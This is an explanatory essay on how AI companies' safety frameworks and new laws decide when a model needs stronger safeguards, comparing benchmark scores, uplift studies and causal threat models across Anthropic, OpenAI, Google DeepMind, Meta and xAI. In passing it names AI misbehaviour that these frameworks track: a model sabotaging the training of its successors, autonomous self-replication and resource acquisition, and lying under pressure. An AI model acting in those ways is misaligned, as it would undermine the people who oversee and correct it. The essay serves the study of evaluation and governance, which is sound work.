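# Benchmark scores and causal threat models as triggers in AI safety frameworks

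## What is a capability threshold, and what can trigger it?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document describing how an AI company will test its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most cover the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in harmful ways. The frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

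### The if-then commitment

The company promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay releasing the model or developing it further until they are.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, gives a worked example. The capability is advising a malicious person on how to make and release a weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The model has the capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably keep even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, where terrorists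 are very unlikely to reach them. Otherwise, anyone who obtained the weights could undo the training that makes the model refuse.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* gave an early outline of the idea in September 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was still called ARC Evals. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its first policy, it thanked ARC Evals for originating the approach. OpenAI published a beta version of its framework before the end of the year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers pledged to write frameworks.

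Part of the attraction was that people who disagreed about AI risk could sign up to the same commitment. Those who expect dangerous models soon get restrictions that take effect when the danger appears, while those who think the worry is premature expect to pay for some testing and little else. The arrangement depends on the evaluations being accurate enough, as METR noted.

### Threshold, test and finding

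A capability threshold is a written description of what a model would have to be able to do, such as guide a novice through making a weapon. A test is a procedure, such as a set of virology questions with an answer key. People often say a model has "crossed a threshold" when it has only scored high on a test. A finding is the judgement people at the company make from the test results and whatever other evidence they can get. A trigger is any evidence or finding the company treats as enough to activate its safeguards.

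Developers can apply stronger safeguards because a model might have reached a threshold, without showing that it has. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model to be over a threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies then strengthened their safeguards as a precaution.

Companies can set an alert threshold, a score below the dangerous level, so that a deeper assessment starts before the model reaches that level. The Carnegie Endowment primer justifies this buffer on the grounds that most tests are easier than the real task, so a good result suggests that the model is close to having the capability but doesn't show whether it already has it.

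*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates reaching a capability threshold from the later decision about whether the company, with its safeguards in place, can acceptably release the model or train it further. Reaching the threshold is therefore not a ban on either. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

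### How far each trigger stands from harm

The candidates for a trigger line up, roughly, by their distance from the harm that everyone is trying to prevent.

| Trigger | What someone observes | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations that went into training | Whether the training produced any dangerous ability |
| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that the model gets right | Whether the skill carries over to real work |
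| Demonstrated task | The model completing a piece of work that experts consider a hard step | Whether a person could make use of it, and whether other steps would still stop them |
| Measured uplift | People with the model doing better than people without it | Whether anyone who intends harm would try, and whether defences would hold |
| Estimated risk | A probability of harm together with its size | Whether the estimate is any good |
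| Threat scenario | An argument that a particular actor could now cause a particular harm | Whether it is the right scenario |

Lawmakers have used compute as a trigger because it is the easiest to measure and developers can forecast it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which applied until the order was reversed in January 2025 (*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, 2025). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for using compute only as a first filter, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms weaken the proxy further by letting developers build dangerous systems with less compute, so a fixed limit can miss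 small models that matter while giving evaluators too many unimportant large ones to examine.

That last objection comes from Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which sorts thresholds into four types: compute, capability, risk and outcome. Capability thresholds are the most common, although the Forum calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk". In its reasoning, they are a compromise between compute and risk, because a model's capabilities are closer to the hazard than its training compute and easier to measure than its risk. But measuring a capability doesn't show how people will use the system after release. Some of the missing factors, according to Koessler and colleagues, are how many malicious actors there are, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues,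 2026) gives the terms of release a separate multiplier, so that a model with public weights can do more expected harm than the same model behind a controlled service.

A capability threshold can be based on quite different kinds of evidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three methods, each more demanding than the last. Testers can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company judged safe, and if the new one is consistently weaker, they can usually stop there. They can also look for a bottleneck, the step of a threat pathway that most limits success. If experts think a lack of hands-on laboratory skill holds novices back, testers check whether the model gets a novice past that point. In the third method, novices attempt a harmless simulation of a long stretch of the pathway, some with the model and some without.

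The difference between those groups is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet. Experiments that measure it are called uplift studies. If 30 out of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 out of 100 succeed with the internet alone, the uplift is ten percentage points. The control group matters because people might succeed without the model. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) proposed a large uplift study in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. A commenter asked what would follow if both groups mostly succeeded. The reply was that this would be bad news about the world, but the model would have made no difference, and safeguards on it would probably not be the way to reduce the risk.

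Risk thresholds limit the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries use similar limits. US aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. But aviation has a long record of failures from which to calculate such probabilities, while AI has almost no record of catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds.

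With an outcome threshold, the company lists results it would not tolerate, writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring them about, and tests whether the model could uniquely enable one of them. This threshold doesn't quite fit as the last row of the table, because a threat scenario mainly traces the steps from a harm back to the model rather than adding another measurement. Without such a scenario, a company has little basis for choosing which task to test or whose uplift to measure.

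Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's cyber security threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm the model adds. Because these are different types of threshold, the same model can reach one company's and not the other's.

### Correlates and causes

Two of these triggers are different ways to tell that a model is dangerous. A benchmark correlate is a test score that tends to rise with a dangerous capability but doesn't measure the harm itself. A causal threat model describes who could cause which harm, through which steps, and how an AI model changes the odds at each step.

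A householder who worries about burst pipes in winter could watch the outdoor thermometer. Pipes burst more often on colder nights, checking the temperature takes almost no effort, and anyone can compare tonight with last night. The householder could also work out how a pipe in this particular house might burst. The pipe in the loft has water standing in it and no insulation, and the heating will be off for a week. This method takes more effort, but it also shows what to fix. Both methods can fail. Once the householder insulates the loft, the same outdoor temperature no longer indicates the same risk. And studying the loft pipe doesn't help if the pipe that bursts is the one to the garden tap, which nobody thought of.

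The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader abilities, so that a developer can infer something about a dangerous domain without testing all of it. It also concedes that benchmarks ignore outside obstacles, such as restricted access to hazardous materials. A causal threat model can include those obstacles, but it depends on experts choosing the right bottleneck. An AI system that fails at the step they test may still help an attacker in ways they didn't test.

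Companies use both benchmark scores and causal threat models, and the threat models often determine which benchmarks they run. People disagree about which should decide whether a threshold has been reached when the scores look alarming but the threat model is incomplete, or when the threat model is complete but the scores don't look alarming.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. If they do too little of it, a low score may reflect the testing rather than the model. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. It is then useless for tracking further progress, however good it was when released.

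Many dangerous-capability tests are also rule-out tests, meaning that failure supports the claim that a model is not dangerous, but a pass does not prove that it is. Righetti gives the example of a test in which models must find the fault in a laboratory procedure. Models did far worse than researchers with PhDs, which was somewhat reassuring. But a later model that passed might still be of little use to a layperson who did not know what to ask or lacked the manual skill to act on the answer.

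Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the argument behind such tests as "safety-through-incompetence", which stops working when models become competent. Righetti warned in 2024 that this could happen as soon as 2025 or 2026. Companies would then have models that passed every available test, but decision-makers would still find the evidence too thin to justify costly measures. The precautionary safeguards of 2025 look a lot like the start of that situation.

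One success shows that a model can do something, but a run of failures may only mean that the testers stopped too early. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a statistical question in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* An evaluator chooses a tolerable success rate p₀, lets the model make n independent attempts, counts k successes, and asks whether those numbers justify concluding that the true rate is below p₀. They found that evaluators rarely provide enough evidence to justify that conclusion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, likewise concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

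A trigger built on such evidence can go wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the company has to pay for safeguards and delay a model that is not dangerous, and users lose the model's benefits. In a missed alarm, the company releases a dangerous model with weak protection, and the harm falls largely on people who had no part in the decision and may never have used the model. The company that sets the trigger therefore bears the full expense and delay of a false alarm, but perhaps only a fraction of the harm from a missed one. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable after the fact, which is one argument for fixing the limit beforehand.

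The Forum advises erring towards including too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. That seems right as long as flagging a model leads only to more tests, but it is much less clear when flagging means locking down the weights or pausing development. A score that justifies an investigation could be a poor reason to halt a project, and METR worried from the start about evaluations that would constantly raise false alarms. People will also disagree about the balance, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes of the thresholds that decide which companies face audits. Some parties would rather accept needless scrutiny, and others would rather accept gaps. Governments face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive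 data may leave the public exposed.

Should a company use benchmark scores that correlate with danger, a causal threat model, or some combination of the two to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, given how well each has tracked danger so far in biology, AI research and cyber security?

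## What triggers do companies and laws use today?

Companies' current frameworks almost always define a threshold by what somebody could do with a model. Companies then use test scores as evidence that a model may have reached the threshold. They differ mainly in how much they publish about how they interpret the scores, and the laws passed so far leave most of that interpretation to them.

### What the thresholds describe

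Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic asks whether the model could stand in for a scarce expert whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. According to the footnotes, the team has millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, perhaps hundreds of such experts exist worldwide, and the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The CB-2 threshold therefore specifies an actor, the actor's resources, a bottleneck and an outcome, but doesn't include a test score.

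Another of Anthropic's thresholds depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. The same model could meet this threshold in one workplace but not in another, so testing the model alone cannot determine whether it does.

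OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a capability must meet before the company tracks it or sets a threshold for it. The first is a causal threat model, meaning an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to harm. The second is a benchmark correlate, meaning tests that closely track the potential for that harm and that either exist or could be built. The harm must also be severe, impossible to bring about in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy.

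OpenAI puts a danger that lacks one of the two on a research list, without a threshold. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on the list because OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources without human help, is there because OpenAI considers the threat models immature. This rule is sensible for a company that wants measurable thresholds, but it means that even a very large danger can go without a threshold because nobody knows how to test for it.

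OpenAI has two levels for the capabilities it tracks. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI then needs safeguards before release. A model is Critical if it opens up an unprecedented kind of threat, which requires safeguards during development too. A model reaches High for biology if it gives a novice with some relevant background meaningful help in creating a known threat, which is close to CB-1.

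Meta uses outcome thresholds, which start from a harm and work backwards to the abilities needed to cause it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, in which the company gives examples of the abilities that each threat scenario would need. One of the outcomes is an automated attack that compromises a well-defended corporate network from start to finish, at a much lower cost than the same service on the black market. Meta would look for the ability to solve complex capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises on practice systems, at a professional level. So even the framework that starts furthest from benchmarks includes an ability that a benchmark could measure.

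Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies mainly on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. In April 2026, version 3.1 added lower levels called tracked capability levels. When a model reaches one of these, the risk is significant but not yet critical, and the company starts a proportionate assessment and some protective measures, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The update also raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

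Any threshold about uplift also needs a baseline, and the companies chose different ones. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising as models improve. Meta promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and protections fail. Stelling and colleagues criticise this rule for defining risk relative to what is already available. Under such a rule, a model could greatly help an attacker without crossing the threshold, because a competitor's model already helps just as much.

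### Which evidence counts

Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model is over a threshold. The first version of its policy, from 2023, instead relied on tests specified beforehand, with rules such as a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the specified tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It said that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It dropped the fixed buffer because it did not think the science of evaluations could support a precise figure.

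The same revision turned one of the original triggers into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, which is something like an alert threshold in the terms used here. Anthropic had planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt on its own, but it later concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards. Anthropic can also determine that a threshold has been met without any test result from an existing model. Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic did this in November 2026 for its automated AI research threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

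OpenAI has kept scores as the first stage of its procedure. Every covered model goes through automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. If no score exceeds its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is not High or Critical and stop there. If the results are less clear, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming (a deliberate attempt to get harmful results out of a model) or a laboratory study. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities.

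A low score can thus come close to showing that a model is below a threshold, but a high score is mostly a reason to investigate further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, acknowledges that some of the company's evaluations can rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot confirm it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold simply because it could not rule that out.

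Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes a broader assessment, in which staff look systematically for risks, analyse the model's capabilities and decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. Like an alert threshold, a tracked capability level gives early notice, but it is a described ability rather than a score, and people still have to judge whether a model has it.

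xAI, the developer of the Grok models, came closest to letting numbers decide. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, scored above the draft's limits on cyber evaluations, and when xAI published the final framework in August, the limits were gone, as Stelling and colleagues note. The August version does contain two other numbers. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted queries. It must also lie less than half of the time on MASK, a public benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Neither number measures a dangerous ability. The query limit tests whether the safeguards work, and MASK tests a tendency to deceive, so a much more capable model could meet both as easily as a weak one.

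### Who decides, and who could check

| Framework | What the threshold describes | Evidence that counts | Who decides | What an outsider could tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | What an actor could do with the model, or what the model could do where people use it | An argument from all the evidence, with no fixed tests | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Can read the argument, but has no agreed test to repeat |
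| OpenAI, April 2025 | A wider or a new route to severe harm | Automated tests with preset scores, then deeper studies and judgement | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Can read the published results, but not work out the verdict from them |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Critical and tracked levels of capability | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment | The company | Can see an alert if the company reports it |
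| Meta, 2025 | Whether the model uniquely enables a listed threat scenario | Tests of the abilities the scenario needs | The company | Can judge the scenario, but not easily whether the model is unique |
| xAI, August 2025 | How often the model answers restricted queries or lies | Two numerical limits | The company | Can run MASK, but needs xAI's queries to check the other limit |

In every case, the people who decide work for the company whose product is at stake. Anthropic gives the final word to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Those two bodies' approval is required only when the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes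 recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most of the other companies' frameworks who has the final say.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that discusses whether it believes it has crossed any thresholds and why. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text. Anthropic must bring in an external reviewer if a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusion. The company's trust can also ask for an external review at other times. A good reviewer can find holes in the argument, but nobody can independently establish that a model is at CB-1, because Anthropic has not committed to any result that would prove it.

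OpenAI's framework omits less, but it does not give the indicative scores, so a laboratory that repeated the same tests would not know which result was supposed to matter. The xAI draft is the only case here in which outsiders could compare a published limit with a model's score and see that the model exceeded it. xAI then dropped the limit, which is some evidence against numerical triggers, although the problem was arguably the company's freedom to change the document rather than the use of a number.

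The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In version 3.4, Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It does promise to delay development in certain situations that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead over them.

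OpenAI's written rule for Critical models is stricter. The company will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. In 2025 it had no Critical model and expected to revise the framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical in cyber security (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework.

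### What the law leaves to the developer

Laws in the EU, California and New York draw on these company frameworks. Legislators use training compute to decide which models a law covers, then largely leave developers to work out what makes a covered model dangerous.

The EU gives companies the most detailed instructions for setting triggers. A company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which requires causal threat modelling. Signatories must write scenarios for how each systemic risk could come about, trace the pathways from the model to the harm (risk modelling), and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They then choose their own tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities.

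The Code uses benchmarks more narrowly. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on the relevant light benchmarks, which are quick and cheap to run. The scenarios for the reference model must also fit the new one, and the company must know of no difference in design, tools or safeguards likely to increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the company does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. A higher score does not make the model dangerous, but it does rule out this exemption.

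This is close to the comparison with an older model that the Frontier Model Forum recommends as a first check, and it makes sense for small updates. It works badly when tests are saturated, because a much stronger model can then get the same score as the reference model. The requirement to consider other known differences should catch some of these cases, but applying it again depends on the company's judgement.

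To meet these requirements, OpenAI's governance framework describes three tiers each for cyber attacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. In cyber security and biology, the upper two tiers largely repeat the wording of the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The governance framework also sets a much lower bar for harm. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

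The lower figures follow California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk and requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify such a risk and how they assess those thresholds. It does not set a threshold, name a test or specify how strong the evidence must be. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

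This gives developers an incentive to keep their commitments vague, because the state can check a precise threshold, while a promise to act on "meaningful uplift" leaves the developer plenty of room to argue. It also matters which document a promise is in. OpenAI designates its governance framework, not the *Preparedness Framework*, as its framework under SB 53, and Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the *Preparedness Framework*. In the governance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the level OpenAI itself decides is acceptable.

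New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). California allows 15 days. In both states, developers write their own thresholds. New York's stricter reporting rule applies only after something has gone wrong, so it cannot replace a trigger meant to go off beforehand.

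### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared twelve company frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria. The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so a large part of the shortfall is not due to missing science.

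Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not the rewritten text. All the scores measure what a company has written down, not whether it is a good idea or whether anybody follows it. This explains some odd-looking results. For example, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also looks at what companies do outside their frameworks, rated Google DeepMind much higher than Meta.

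Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. They scored Meta at 41 percent on risk modelling, xAI at 31 percent, and the other companies between 4 and 29 percent. No company attaches a probability and a severity to its scenarios, and none commits to updating its threat model with what its red-teamers discover. The companies have hardly any process for finding kinds of danger they have not already listed. So most companies define their thresholds in causal terms without publishing the causal model meant to justify them.

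xAI's result also shows how little a published threat model can guarantee. It set out a biological and chemical weapons pathway in five steps, which Stelling and colleagues considered the best example in the industry. Yet it scored 5 percent on risk treatment, meaning what a company does to reduce the risk, and that was the lowest score of the twelve.

The companies did no better on thresholds. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less for quantitative capability thresholds, mostly because they use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. Ten barely track changes outside the model, such as attackers' growing skill or the falling cost of drawing out a model's abilities. No company shows in advance that the safeguards it pairs with a threshold would keep the remaining risk within a stated limit.

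## What must a benchmark score show to serve as a warning?

Whatever a company's threshold describes, its first evidence about a new model is usually a set of test scores, because automated tests are quick to run. A score can serve as a warning if it rises when danger rises. One reason to trust scores as warnings is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on nearly all the others. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a company can use its scores to learn something about abilities it has not tested.

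### How closely scores move together

Researchers usually measure the pattern with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 across all pairs of 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds, such as maths and coding. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, and every pair was positively correlated. That average comes from the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, where a configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort.

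Scores on tests of hazardous knowledge also tend to rise with general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared 26 chat models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. It found correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between the models' scores and their general capability. For comparison, the correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two main US college admission tests, is about 0.82.

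A general factor summarises all these correlations at once. It is the weighted average of test scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. Psychologists have found one in human test scores since 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* all report one for AI models, as do Zhu and Ren and colleagues.

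| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation that one factor accounts for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half |

The factor looks most dominant where there are the fewest tests, so the 90 percent figure is probably partly due to the short list. But half is still a lot for a collection that includes coding, maths, games and video.

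### From many scores to one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this regularity into a single number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in work that Google DeepMind funded. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three quantities:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100 percent. If α_b is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and a model one unit better scores 73 percent. But moving from three units above the difficulty to four raises the score only from 95 to 98 percent. The benchmark is then close to saturation, meaning it has become so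 easy for the model that the same gain in capability barely changes the score.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on both models' benchmarks. This lets the index span years in which individual benchmarks came into and fell out of use. Epoch AI says the index now uses 41 benchmarks. The nonprofit SecureBio uses the same method for a Bio Capabilities Index.

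The index correlates with its component benchmarks at a median of 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. High correlations are partly expected, because the index is built from those benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) provides a better check. It estimates a capability scale separately, and that scale agrees with Epoch's at 0.93 across 504 models.

A more useful test is whether such an index predicts something else. Ho and colleagues tested whether it predicts METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. They fitted a line on about 60 percent of the models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85 percent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Some individual benchmarks did better than the index,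 but those results were based on at most 13 models.

Zhu ran a similar check on four tests meant to resemble paid work. The plain average of a model's other eleven scores accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the score left out. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Epoch's index correlated positively with all nine measures of how well 24 models forecast events in simulated worlds. The ranking of individual models was much less stable, and some moved up to 13 places when the prompts changed.

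An index can also help a company decide where to set an alert threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A company that knows the pace can work out how big a buffer it needs. But the forecasts are imprecise. Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a forecast of models that can complete tasks 17 working weeks long, with a range from under 3 weeks to 30.

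### Comparing a new model with one judged safe

It is reasonable to clear a weak model by comparison because abilities are correlated. A new model that scores below an older one on a company's tests is probably also weaker at things the company has not tested. The Frontier Model Forum advises more caution as models get closer to a threshold. A company can ignore a modest gain when a model is so far below the threshold that even a large measurement error would not put it in the dangerous range, but a gain of a few points near the threshold might be meaningful progress towards danger. The Forum also warns that a model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even if it looks weaker on the older tests.

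Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, compares the model with a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had already judged to be below the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. Because Opus 4.8 looked weaker overall, Anthropic ran only automated tests on it for chemical and biological risk, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials. On nine general life-science tests, Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven, equally well on one and better on one.

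In two of the dangerous-capability tests, Opus 4.8 unexpectedly outscored Mythos Preview on at least one measure. On a test of evading a safety screen, Opus 4.8 succeeded in seven cases out of ten and Mythos Preview in none. Anthropic attributed this mainly to its grading script, which had penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, the older model. On a test of biological sequence modelling, Opus 4.8 was slightly better at prediction (0.786 against 0.768) but worse at design. Anthropic concluded that neither result indicated a material increase in risk.

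Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic arrived at them after seeing the scores. Even in this fairly easy case, people had to decide which scores to count. Any mistake in the original clearance also carries over to the comparison. That clearance relied both on Mythos Preview's scores and on assessments that it was weak in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) partly addresses this problem. A model cleared by comparison can become the reference for the next one only if it goes through the full assessment, so small increases should not build up unnoticed from one model to the next. But the Code accepts a reference model that was on the market before the Code was published, provided the company knows enough about the model and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Some reference models may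 therefore never have had a full assessment.

Comparing a new model with others works best when nobody has trained the new model specifically for the dangerous skill. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those on the more capable Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic had not optimised Sonnet 5 for cyber work, and thought that any cyber skill the model had probably came from its general capabilities.

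### Why the scores move together

Much of the correlation between benchmarks may arise because newer models do better on almost all of them. Shoe size and reading ability are correlated across a school for a similar reason, since older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, but within a single class shoe size barely predicts who reads well. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, and some of its data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models.

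Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting every score for date reduced the factor's share of what the tests have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. But with only 96 configurations, the uncertainty on that drop ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so it is hard to say how much of the factor only reflects the passage of time. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem with size in an older set of models, where the dominant factor looked like a stand-in for the number of parameters. By Zhu's account, removing the effect of size cut the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

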